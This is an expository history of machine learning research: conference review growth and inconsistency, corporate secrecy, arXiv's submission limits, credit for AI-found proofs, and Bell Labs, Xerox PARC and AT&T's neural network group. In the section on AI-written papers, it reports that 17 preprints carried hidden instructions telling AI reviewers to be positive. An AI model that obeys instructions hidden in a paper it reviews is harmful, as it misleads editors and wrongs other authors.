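In 2018 ICLR also began to hide authors' names from referees. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017), by Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin, had tested this at another computer science conference. Each paper went to two referees who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 1.6 for papers by famous authors and for those from top universities, and by 2.1 for those from top companies. Hiding names therefore helps researchers without fame or a prestigious affiliation, but preprints make this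 less effective, because a referee can often find the authors by searching for the title.

### Twenty thousand submissions

The table gives the number of papers that authors submitted to each conference.

| Year | NeurIPS | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,240 | 490 |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 2,594 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 11,672 |

ICLR received 19,797 submissions for its 2026 round, 70% more than the year before, according to *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* (root, 2025). Attendance has also grown. More than 16,000 people went to NeurIPS in Vancouver in 2024, and in 2026 the conference is using three sites, in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta.

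NeurIPS (2025) lists 5,290 accepted papers and 21,921 technical reviewers. That is about one reviewer per submission, so if each paper gets four reviews, each reviewer has to write about four. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) says growth makes it harder to find enough reviewers and to apply the same standard to every paper.

NeurIPS has measured how consistently it applies its standard for accepting papers. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The two committees judged the same 166 papers, with the following results.

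| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **First committee accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **First committee rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers, or 26%, and each rejected about half of what the other had accepted. Both accepted 22 papers. If they had picked papers at random, they would have agreed on about 44 × 43 / 166 ≈ 11 acceptances, so their decisions were better than chance but still far from reliable. They agreed much more often on what to reject.

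In 2021 the conference repeated the test with 882 papers. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers and that about half the accepted papers would change if the process ran again. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014 without any clear loss of consistency, but they have since more than doubled again.

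In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' quality scores for the 2014 papers with the citations those papers later received. They found no correlation among the accepted papers, but among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

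This kind of randomness favours large groups. If each paper has an even chance of acceptance, a student who submits one will be rejected half the time, while a laboratory that submits four will get at least one accepted 94% of the time. The student can resubmit to the next conference, but that takes months and adds to reviewers' workload.

### Companies stop explaining how their models work

Free papers and free code had become normal by 2019. But when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, that February, it released only a much smaller version. It held back the full model, the training data and the training code because people might use them to produce fake news or spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

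Critics complained that the delay kept academics from studying the model while OpenAI enjoyed the publicity. The delay also provided limited protection, since in August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Still, the model was available to everyone by the end of the staged release, and OpenAI had published a paper explaining its design.

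OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, amount of compute, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said the company had been wrong to share its work so openly.

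In a January 2016 email to Elon Musk, which OpenAI published in 2024, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Openness had helped companies attract researchers who wanted to publish, but it became a commercial disadvantage once the papers described products.

Google made a similar change. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, had told staff to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind could delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. One researcher there said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. Google DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year,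 but it could do that and still withhold the few that matter most to competitors.

Meta stayed open longer and let people download the weights of its Llama models. But in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released, and that autumn The Information reported that Meta had added another review before its researchers could publish. LeCun, who had founded Meta's AI laboratory, left soon afterwards.

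The safety argument for secrecy is strongest for weights, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them, and for methods that would help someone cause serious harm. It is much weaker for the sources of training data, which outsiders need to know to check, for instance, whether the data included the questions in a test. Competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits better explain why companies keep those sources secret. The argument that disclosing even a model's size helps rivals catch up, and so speeds up a dangerous race, would justify keeping almost anything secret.

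The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of the index's questions and companies changed between the two years, so the comparison is rough. One exception to the trend is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and later described the model's training in a peer-reviewed paper in Nature.

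In 2026 the leading companies often publish striking results without going through a journal or a conference. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted four pages on his own website announcing that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that a formal proof of 17 million lines appeared the same day, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Days later Anthropic and OpenAI each posted a proof of another old conjecture on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone with enough computing power can check such a proof without knowing how the company trained the model that found it.

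Secrecy can also leave outsiders to guess at results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a weekend later that November when rumours spread that Anthropic had broken the encryption that protects the internet. The company then announced a much smaller result, an attack on a little-used encryption method. The attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. Benjamin Recht, who had compared deep learning to alchemy in 2017, called it irresponsible to let the rumours continue.

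### AI-written papers and the limit on submissions

Peer review relies on papers taking much longer to write than to judge. With language models, weak papers can now take less time to write than to judge, and some referees have responded by using the same tools. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, examined about 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as entirely AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes and Pangram has a reason to promote it, but even half that share would be thousands of reviews. Some authors have tried to exploit referees' use of AI. In July 2025 Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be positive.

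Organisers have mostly responded with restrictions. NeurIPS (2026) allows AI only for copy-editing and similar changes in position papers, which argue for a point of view. Price (2026), in *Repositories*, reports that SocArXiv, a preprint site for the social sciences, turned away papers on AI for about three months from November 2025.

arXiv tightened its submission rules three times between late 2025 and spring 2026. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address had previously been enough (Gault, 2026). That spring it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist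 (CERN Courier, 2026). A critic in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that the staff could check so many papers, and noted that arXiv's stated mission was to share research quickly and freely, not to check its quality.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, including papers that moderators reject. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when arXiv also received almost 9,000 support requests. Between September 2024 and September 2026, submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold, while those in other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026).

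Tom Dietterich, who had campaigned for free access in 2001 and 2018, defended the limit as chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council. He told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many poor papers and taking up the volunteers' time, which delayed good papers by days or weeks. This largely fits his earlier campaigning, since a free archive is of little use if nobody can find the good papers in it. But the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. An astrophysicist writing on the blog telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit.

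Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, which had the same number of working days. The limit may still have had some effect, because October is usually busier. In 2024 submissions rose by about 17% from September to October, although October had two extra working days that year. The total is also a poor test of the limit if Dietterich is right that a few people cause much of the trouble. Moderators' workload and the delay for ordinary papers would be better measures, but one month is too short to judge either.

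The endorsement rule may matter more to outsiders than the limit does. Few newcomers have three good papers to submit in a month, but many don't know an established author who would vouch for them. Paul Werbos, who could not find a backer for backpropagation in 1981, could have posted two papers a month under the new limit, but only after finding someone to endorse him.

### Who counts as an author

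When an AI system finds a proof, it is not obvious who should be listed as the author. A few papers listed ChatGPT as an author soon after its release in late 2022. Early in 2023, Nature, Science and arXiv ruled this out, largely because a program cannot take responsibility for what it writes. But a company can post a proof in its own GitHub repository without an editor's permission. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, by November 2026 OpenAI was signing papers as a company and Anthropic was listing Claude as an author.

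Many mathematicians object, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves credit for humans. Sloman's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (2026) describes it as an attempt to stop AI from overpowering people in mathematics. But András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge, whether the results come from humans, AI or both. He admits that he fears for his own job, and thinks colleagues often confuse that fear with the purpose of mathematics.

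Others want authors to say exactly what the AI did. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. His own essay begins with a disclosure that he asked a model for words when he could remember only their definitions. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, opened every new paper in two areas of mathematics during a week in September to look for such statements, and planned to write politely to some of the authors about their duty to report their methods. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some use of AI, according to the same Quanta article on authorship. The share that used AI is probably higher, because papers that disclose nothing are hard to check.

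Naming an author gives someone credit and makes someone answerable for mistakes. Accountability matters a great deal for an experiment, because readers need a person who can explain the data and correct the paper. It matters less for a proof that a computer has checked line by line. Listing a company as the author meets readers' need only if the company also names someone who will reply to them.

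Credit is harder to settle. By Schmidhuber's rule that credit belongs to the inventor, a mathematician who only posed the question should not be the sole author of the proof. But naming the model as an author advertises the company that sells it and leaves out the people whose published work the model learned from. A detailed statement of who did what would be more accurate than either byline, though hiring committees would need more time to read it.

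## Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and neural network research inside AT&T

Researchers at Bell Labs published under their own names, but the company owned what they invented. In *Memories*, a history of the laboratory where he worked in the 1960s, Noll (2015) recalls that new employees signed over the rights to all their inventions for a dollar bill.

AT&T's Bell Labs and Xerox PARC are the usual models of an industrial research laboratory, a company's research organisation with some freedom from immediate product work. PARC, which the photocopier company Xerox opened in California in 1970, was much smaller. Bell Labs also contributed directly to deep learning by paying LeCun and his colleagues to work on neural networks until 1996.

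### How telephone customers paid for research

AT&T had very little competition. In 1956 it owned or controlled 98% of the long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of the local ones (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*). Its local operating companies bought their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which relied on Bell Labs for its technology.

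The operating companies paid AT&T a fee under the licence contract. In return, according to a later court opinion by Judge Mercure, they could use all of AT&T's patents and the research and systems engineering of Bell Labs. The California Public Utilities Commission (1979) traces this arrangement to AT&T's decision, early in the century, to centralise research and certain services. Regulators let telephone companies charge enough to cover their approved costs and earn a return on their investments, so customers ultimately paid for the research through what MIT Technology Review called a "research tax" on every call.

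By Noll's figures, the Bell System (AT&T and its subsidiaries) spent about $2.80 of every $100 it took in during the mid-1960s on research and development, and only about 30 cents of that on research. About 6% of Bell Labs' staff worked in the formal research area. Gilliam's *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* gives other estimates, ranging from 7% to 18%. Most of the labs' 14,000 employees in 1965 developed equipment such as switches and cables, or worked for the military.

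Steady funding let Bell Labs pursue long projects. Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, admires this patience and gives the example of the cellular telephone network, which Bell Labs first conceived in the late 1940s and began testing in Chicago in the late 1970s. Butler (2010), who co-wrote a history of Western Electric, is more critical. *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* found that AT&T often delayed its own inventions because, as a monopoly, it could spread them out to protect its returns. The cellular network also faced serious technical and regulatory obstacles, so AT&T was not solely responsible for that delay, though competition would have given it more reason to hurry.

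### The decree that opened Bell's patents

In 1949 the American government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department lobbied against a break-up because it considered the company vital to national defence. The case ended in 1956 with a settlement called a consent decree. AT&T stayed whole, but it had to license all its existing patents without charge and stay out of industries other than telecommunications. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the country. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported at the time that companies using the free patents had to offer AT&T licences to their own at a reasonable fee.

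According to PBS, Bell Labs had already begun selling licences for the transistor, its best-known invention, in late 1951 for $25,000 each. Mervin Kelly, who ran Bell Labs, wanted to show during the lawsuit that the company shared its inventions willingly. He also expected other laboratories to improve the transistor, which would help AT&T.

To measure the effect of the decree, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. The published version compares Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners. In the working paper, citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations in total, in the first five years. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies, which had probably found it easier to negotiate licences before the decree.

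Patent citations did not increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Rivals could now use Bell's designs for free, but they had almost no customers because the operating companies still bought from Western Electric. Citations are an imperfect measure, since an inventor may cite a patent without having needed it. Still, the difference between industries is what one would expect if free patents help only companies that can also find customers.

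### How researchers chose their problems

Former Bell Labs staff disagree about how free they were. Douglas Osheroff, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, said of his part of Bell Labs that "we were allowed to research whatever we wanted". Corneliussen (2013) quotes him in *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's "gold standard for innovation"?*, a survey of how the press uses Bell Labs as a model. Noll says there was "not complete freedom", but that managers knew how to make it seem complete.

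According to Noll, managers hired scientists whose interests already matched the company's. Department heads met every year to rank their staff, and the ranking affected pay. Managers could end a project that had produced nothing significant after several years, as they did with a study of intelligence in pigeons. Osheroff's and Noll's accounts are compatible, because a physicist whose work was going well might never notice these limits. Noll noticed them in the 1970s, after he worked out that residential customers were subsidising business customers. AT&T was fighting another antitrust suit at the time, and by his account the company told him to leave Bell Labs as punishment.

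Gilliam describes the limits as a "long leash, but a narrow fence". James Fisk, a president of Bell Labs, thought that out of a thousand scientific problems a hundred or so would be interesting, but only one or two would benefit both science and the company. Bell Labs steered researchers towards those few in several ways. Researchers had to help engineers who asked, which kept them aware of the telephone system's faults. About a tenth of the staff were systems engineers, who studied new research and the running of the network, including repair costs and which materials wore out. They matched researchers with problems worth solving.

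One such problem was the lead sheathing on telephone cables. Bell chemists replaced the lead with polyethylene, a plastic, and an executive often pointed out that the savings exceeded Bell Labs' research spending for the whole decade. A chemist working alone might never have learned how much the company spent on sheathing.

When John Pierce, the critic of speech recognition, joined Bell Labs in 1936, his managers told him to do research on vacuum tubes and left him alone. He called this "close to cruel and unusual punishment", and worked out what to do only by talking to people who needed better tubes. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, did have the freedom Bell Labs is known for, riding a unicycle down the corridors and building machines that played chess. But this was mostly after he became famous, and when he left for MIT in 1956 he wrote that it had always seemed "something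 of a special favor".

Theorists and engineers worked closely together. Kelly chose a mixture of specialists for the team that invented the transistor in 1947. In 1955 Morris Tanenbaum made an improved transistor from silicon that metallurgists at Bell Labs had specially prepared for him, and he saw at once that it would be easy to manufacture. Ideas also moved between very different subjects. Bruce Bogert, who did military research, helped invent a mathematical method for identifying underground disturbances. Manfred Schroeder read about it and thought it could measure the pitch of a voice, and Noll showed that it could. The Belfer Center's *Three common misconceptions about the nature and nurture of research* warns against thinking that technology at Bell Labs simply followed from science. The laser depended on earlier physics, but the silicon transistor owed at least as much to skill with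 materials.

The designers of Bell Labs' Murray Hill campus probably wanted people to meet, but there is less reason to think that they made the corridors long for that purpose. A Bell Labs executive explained that the buildings were connected to encourage "free interchange and close contact" between departments. In the most popular story about Bell Labs, managers built long corridors so that scientists would bump into each other. Gertner says that Kelly designed the campus to make people walk and mingle, but Noll, who worked there, calls the corridor story a myth.

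Bell Labs sometimes misjudged what customers wanted, despite its close ties to the telephone system. It spent more than $500 million developing the Picturephone, a video telephone that went on sale in Chicago in 1971. According to Noll, the only consumer research was a demonstration at the 1964 World's Fair, and hardly anyone wanted a Picturephone.

### Xerox PARC

Xerox paid for PARC with profits from photocopiers, a market that its patents protected for many years. The laboratory was in Palo Alto, across the country from the head office. Robert Taylor, who had managed ARPA's funding for computing research, recruited many of PARC's computer scientists from projects he had supported at ARPA. Taylor was very well connected, but he was an outsider by credentials because his degrees were in psychology and he had no doctorate.

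Taylor's Computer Science Laboratory at PARC had a few dozen researchers and almost no layers of management. Each week one member presented an idea and the others tried to find fault with it. Researchers chose which projects to join, and they mostly built systems for their own daily use, whereas Bell Labs took its problems from the telephone network. By 1973 they had the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a screen that could display pictures, and were developing Ethernet, a way of connecting such computers.

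Xerox made little money from the computers. Its commercial version, the Star, went on sale in 1981 at about $16,600 per workstation, the same year IBM introduced a personal computer for about a tenth of the price. Steve Jobs and a team from Apple had visited PARC in 1979, and Apple's Macintosh used many of the same ideas. Robert Metcalfe, one of Ethernet's inventors, left to found 3Com, and John Warnock and Charles Geschke left to found the software company Adobe. In *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities* (2002), the business scholar Henry Chesbrough followed 35 companies that grew out of Xerox's research. Those that reached the stock market were eventually worth, together, about twice as much as Xerox.

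This comparison is a little unfair to Xerox. The companies changed a great deal after they left, often with outside investors and different products, and nobody knows whether they would have grown as large inside a photocopier company. Xerox also did very well from the laser printer, another PARC invention. Gary Starkweather began work on it at a Xerox laboratory in New York State, where his managers discouraged him, and he moved to PARC to continue. Michael Hiltzik argues in his history *Dealers of Lightning* (1999) that laser printing repaid the cost of PARC many times over.

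Xerox already had factories, salespeople and customers for copiers, so it could sell a printer. It had much less experience selling computers to offices. Bell Labs had rarely faced this problem, because its parent company, AT&T, usually manufactured and bought the lab's useful inventions.

### A neural network department at AT&T

AT&T gave up that arrangement when it settled another antitrust suit. On 1 January 1984 its local operating companies became independent, and the licence fee ended. AT&T kept Western Electric and most of Bell Labs, and the government lifted the 1956 ban on selling computers. *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996* (Law, 2023) reports press estimates that the company's assets fell from about $152 billion to $34 billion. Robert Lucky, by then an executive, recalled that the old 1% fee disappeared "and with it the blue sky thinking".

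The change may have been less sudden than Lucky remembered. A few years after the break-up, Noll added up research and development funding and staff across AT&T's successor companies for the National Science Foundation, and found that both had held up well. The break-up seems at first to have affected the kind of research that managers wanted.

The Adaptive Systems Research Department opened in Holmdel, New Jersey, in 1984. Its founders, Richard Howard and Larry Jackel, came from outside AI. They ran departments that worked on microelectronics and electronic devices, and their original aim was to build neural networks in silicon. AT&T had recently become free to sell computers and was under pressure to find products, so a group that combined chips with a new kind of computing was easy to justify. Neural networks were still out of fashion, and the backpropagation paper did not appear until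 1986.

The group needed a practical task, and the US Postal Service wanted machines to read the ZIP codes on envelopes. It supplied thousands of images of handwritten digits. In 1988 John Denker, Howard, Jackel and six colleagues reported a system that combined a neural network with more conventional techniques and misread 6% of the digits. The group estimated that people misread 2.5%, but that estimate is hard to check because it came from a private communication between colleagues, which Vapnik cited in a 1991 paper.

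LeCun's 1989 network learned its own feature detectors through backpropagation and reduced the error to 5%, and a larger version in 1990 reduced it to 3.4%. This was close to the human estimate, but a ZIP code has five digits. If the errors are independent, the chance of reading all five correctly is

$$(1 - 0.034)^5 \approx 0.84,$$

so the 1990 network would have misread about one code in six. The 1988 system would have misread more than one in four. A post office could not use either without some way of catching the doubtful cases.

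### The people behind the digit reader

In 1993 Craig Nohl, a Bell Labs researcher, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the system could read about three quarters of handwritten ZIP codes. It sent the rest to a person for sorting. A company spokesman had said the year before that the research would free people from drudgery, but it also left some of them to read the worst handwriting.

Law mainly argues that the network depended on a great deal of human work that its makers' language tended to hide. Postal workers collected, sorted and photographed the envelopes. Contractors and researchers at the State University of New York developed a way to find the codes and separate the digits. Stray marks then had to be removed and the images scaled to the same size before they went into the network. LeCun and his colleagues called this "minimal preprocessing" in 1989, though they acknowledged that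 separating the digits was very difficult. Readers of newspapers that compared the network to a brain would naturally have credited the machine with all of this work.

Law is right about the labour, but "concealed" is too strong for some of it. The papers described how the digits were prepared, and Nohl told a newspaper exactly what happened to the difficult quarter. Denker also publicly objected to people who promoted neural networks as general problem solvers. The comparison with the brain was probably more misleading in publicity than in the technical work. Law's point applies well beyond Bell Labs. ImageNet later needed tens of millions of human judgements, and most accounts of AlexNet's victory say little or nothing about the people who made them.

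### Reading cheques, and the end of the group

AT&T first tried the technology on its own paperwork. One system let staff search the company's technical publications, another processed orders for new services, and a third turned scanned tables into text. The most successful use was reading cheques in banks. AT&T had bought NCR, a maker of computers and banking machines, in 1991, so the researchers again had a manufacturer inside the company. Communications of the ACM names LeCun and Bengio, then a postdoctoral researcher, among the creators of the cheque reader that NCR adopted in 1996 after field trials.

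A cheque reader has to find the amount and divide it into digits before it can recognise them. Early systems made these decisions separately, so they could not later correct a mistake in dividing the digits. The new reader kept several possible ways of dividing the amount, scored the digits in each, and chose the best combination overall. LeCun and three colleagues reported in 1998 that on 646 business cheques with printed amounts, it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. The previous system had also misread 1%, but it had rejected 31%. People had to process the rejected cheques by hand, so the new reader cut this work by nearly half. LeCun estimated that such machines eventually read more than 10% of all cheques in the United States.

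In 1996, the year NCR adopted the cheque reader, AT&T split into three companies. Lucent took the equipment business and most of Bell Labs, and NCR became independent. LeCun stayed with AT&T, which kept about a quarter of the researchers. The cheque reader's inventors now worked for a telephone company that no longer made cheque readers or the chips to run them, and AT&T moved LeCun to other projects.

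The group broke up gradually. Bengio left for Montreal in 1993. LeCun, Vapnik and Léon Bottou, LeCun's collaborator since his student days, went to the Princeton laboratory of the Japanese company NEC in about 2002, and LeCun moved to New York University the next year. Some neural network research continued at Lucent. Alan Gelperin, who studied how slugs remember smells, and Sebastian Seung, later an early member of Hinton's CIFAR programme, had designed an electronic nose for supermarket checkouts that could tell broccoli from lettuce.

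AT&T therefore supported neural networks for about 12 years, but these were not the field's hardest years. The department opened as the first lean period was ending, grew during the boom of the late 1980s, and lost its purpose soon after the second decline began. Its support was still valuable because it gave one small group custom chips, data from the Postal Service and a manufacturer with banks as customers, a combination that a university would have struggled to provide. Jackel, who ran the department, was also loyal to the method. In 1995 he bet Vapnik a dinner that by 2000 there would be a good theory of why large neural networks worked, and he lost. Vapnik also lost his bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use them.

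AT&T gave up on neural networks despite the cheque reader's success, largely because the company's split removed the businesses that used them. Many university departments also turned against neural networks, but a department rarely sells off the users of its research. The skills survived because LeCun, Bengio and others took them elsewhere. AT&T had paid for much of the early work on convolutional networks, but other companies got most of the benefit.

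### Why companies withdrew from basic research

The rest of Bell Labs was changing too. By the late 1990s about half of Lucent's researchers worked on projects with its business units, according to MIT Technology Review. Managers had reduced research in areas such as robotics and superconductivity and expanded it in software. Morale had collapsed in the early 1990s, and so many scientists left for the University of California, Santa Barbara, that former colleagues called the university Bell Labs West. Charles Townes, a co-inventor of the laser, thought the change "a great loss for the country". Tony Tyson, an astrophysicist still at Bell Labs, thought the tension between science and business was healthy. The laboratory led the world in citations in the physical sciences from 1990 to 1997, though some of those papers would have come from research that began before these changes.

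Osheroff thought that other companies had closed or reduced their laboratories because the research gave them no competitive advantage. The economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi tested this idea in *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018). They matched American companies with the scientific papers their employees published between 1980 and 2006, and found that publication had declined in a range of industries. They also estimated that the stock market value associated with a company's papers had fallen, while the value associated with its patents had held steady. Investors still wanted inventions, but they seemed to put less value on research done inside the company.

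*The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (2020), by Arora, Belenzon and two colleagues, explains why many American companies built their own laboratories in the early twentieth century. Universities were relatively weak, and antitrust law made it risky for a large company to grow by buying its competitors. After the Second World War, federal money made universities much stronger, and from the 1980s companies could more easily buy inventions from universities or start-ups. Research's share of business spending on research and development fell from about 30% in 1985 to below 20% in 2015.

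Rivals' use of published research also mattered. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer looked at which patents cited about 800,000 papers by company scientists. Companies produced more research when their own patents used it, and less when their rivals' patents did. This fits AT&T's history, since the company could share the transistor safely while it was a monopoly with an assured market, but had to worry about competitors after 1984.

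One reason for caution is that companies may have kept doing research but published less of it. Arora and his colleagues concluded that this could not explain most of the decline, but secrecy is difficult to measure. The stock market could also have been wrong about the value of science. And business spending on research and development more than doubled in real terms between 1985 and 2015, so companies probably spent more on research in 2015 than in 1985, even though its share fell from 30% to a little under 20%. The figures show that companies moved towards development, but not that they did less research overall.

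The decline also does not necessarily mean that society lost out, because universities took over much of the work. Arora and his colleagues argue that universities are a poor substitute in one respect, because they rarely bring together many disciplines on the scale needed to turn a discovery into a product. The cheque reader is a fair example of a product that needed this kind of collaboration. But their study of publications stops six years before AlexNet, in 2006, when large companies had little reason to compete for people who knew how to train neural networks.

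## How research moved into companies, and whether they resemble the old laboratories

In December 2012, two months after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, Hinton auctioned a company with no products, whose three employees were himself and his AlexNet co-authors, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and a young London company called DeepMind sent bids by email, while Hinton ran the auction from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, where NIPS was meeting. He stopped the bidding at $44 million, although it might have gone higher, and chose Google. The price was nearly nine times what CIFAR had budgeted for his programme over ten years.

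Google wanted the three men for Google Brain, the group that had trained a network on 16,000 processor cores that summer. In January 2014 it also bought DeepMind, for a reported £400 million. Facebook had hired LeCun in December 2013 to set up a research laboratory, and let him keep his post at New York University. Bengio was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who stayed at his university full time.

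OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, partly because its founders did not want one company to control AI. It still had to compete with companies for staff, and it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, its first full year, according to its tax filings. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money for chips and salaries. In 2021 some of its senior researchers left to found Anthropic.

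Few of these groups have kept the form their founders gave them. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in April 2023, and Hinton left the next month to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, with the original non-profit holding about a quarter of the shares. LeCun left Meta, formerly Facebook, at the end of 2025.

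### The transformer and its eight authors

In 2017, researchers at Google wrote the most influential paper of this period, *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. Earlier translation networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time, so a computer could not easily divide the work. A transformer compares all the words with each other at once, which suits GPUs.

It works out three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. Write $q_i$, $k_i$ and $v_i$ for those of word $i$, and $d$ for the length of the query. The network then replaces its description of word $i$ with a weighted average of all the values:

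$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

In "the animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", training can give "it" a query that matches the key of "animal". If we ignore the other words, and "animal" scores 2 and "street" scores 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the new description of "it" comes mostly from "animal".

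According to Steven Levy's 2024 account in Wired, Noam Shazeer, one of Google's most experienced programmers, joined the project that became "Attention Is All You Need" after he overheard colleagues discussing it as he walked down a corridor. People like to imagine that Bell Labs worked this way. The larger of the paper's two networks trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, using public collections of translated sentences. Many university departments could have afforded that, so Google's advantage in 2017 probably came more from having these people work near each other than from its chips.

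"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors, all of whom had left Google by the end of 2023. Illia Polosukhin left first, in 2017, to start a company that later moved into cryptocurrency. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI, and the others founded companies including Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo. Noam Shazeer left in 2021 because Google would not release a chatbot he had helped to build. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with his start-up, Character.AI, that brought him back.

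Transformers, like the inventions of Xerox PARC, made other companies rich. Google was much quicker than Xerox to use what its researchers had found, and had transformers in its search engine by 2019, but its competitors could learn the method from the published paper.

### Where the people and the computing power are

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* summarises a 2023 study by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson of how far AI research had moved into companies. Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020. They also hired eight times as many AI professors away from American universities as they had in 2006. Company researchers co-authored 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. Companies built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010.

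The trend for new PhDs has since changed direction. The table gives the first jobs of people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada, from a survey reported by Stanford HAI. The last column shows companies' share of those who went to a company, a university or the government.

| Year | Companies | Universities | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 67% |
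| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

Companies hired about as many new PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, while universities hired nearly twice as many. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain. It does for new graduates, but a university job straight after a doctorate is often temporary. The survey also does not cover professors who leave or students who never finish, and it ends before the hiring contests of 2025.

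Companies still build most notable AI models. Of the 95 that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, companies built 87 on their own, universities built one, and five were joint projects. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Meta, which has built more notable models since 2014 than anyone except Google, released only three. People choose the models by hand, partly based on how often other researchers cite them, so the list may miss good academic work that attracted little attention.

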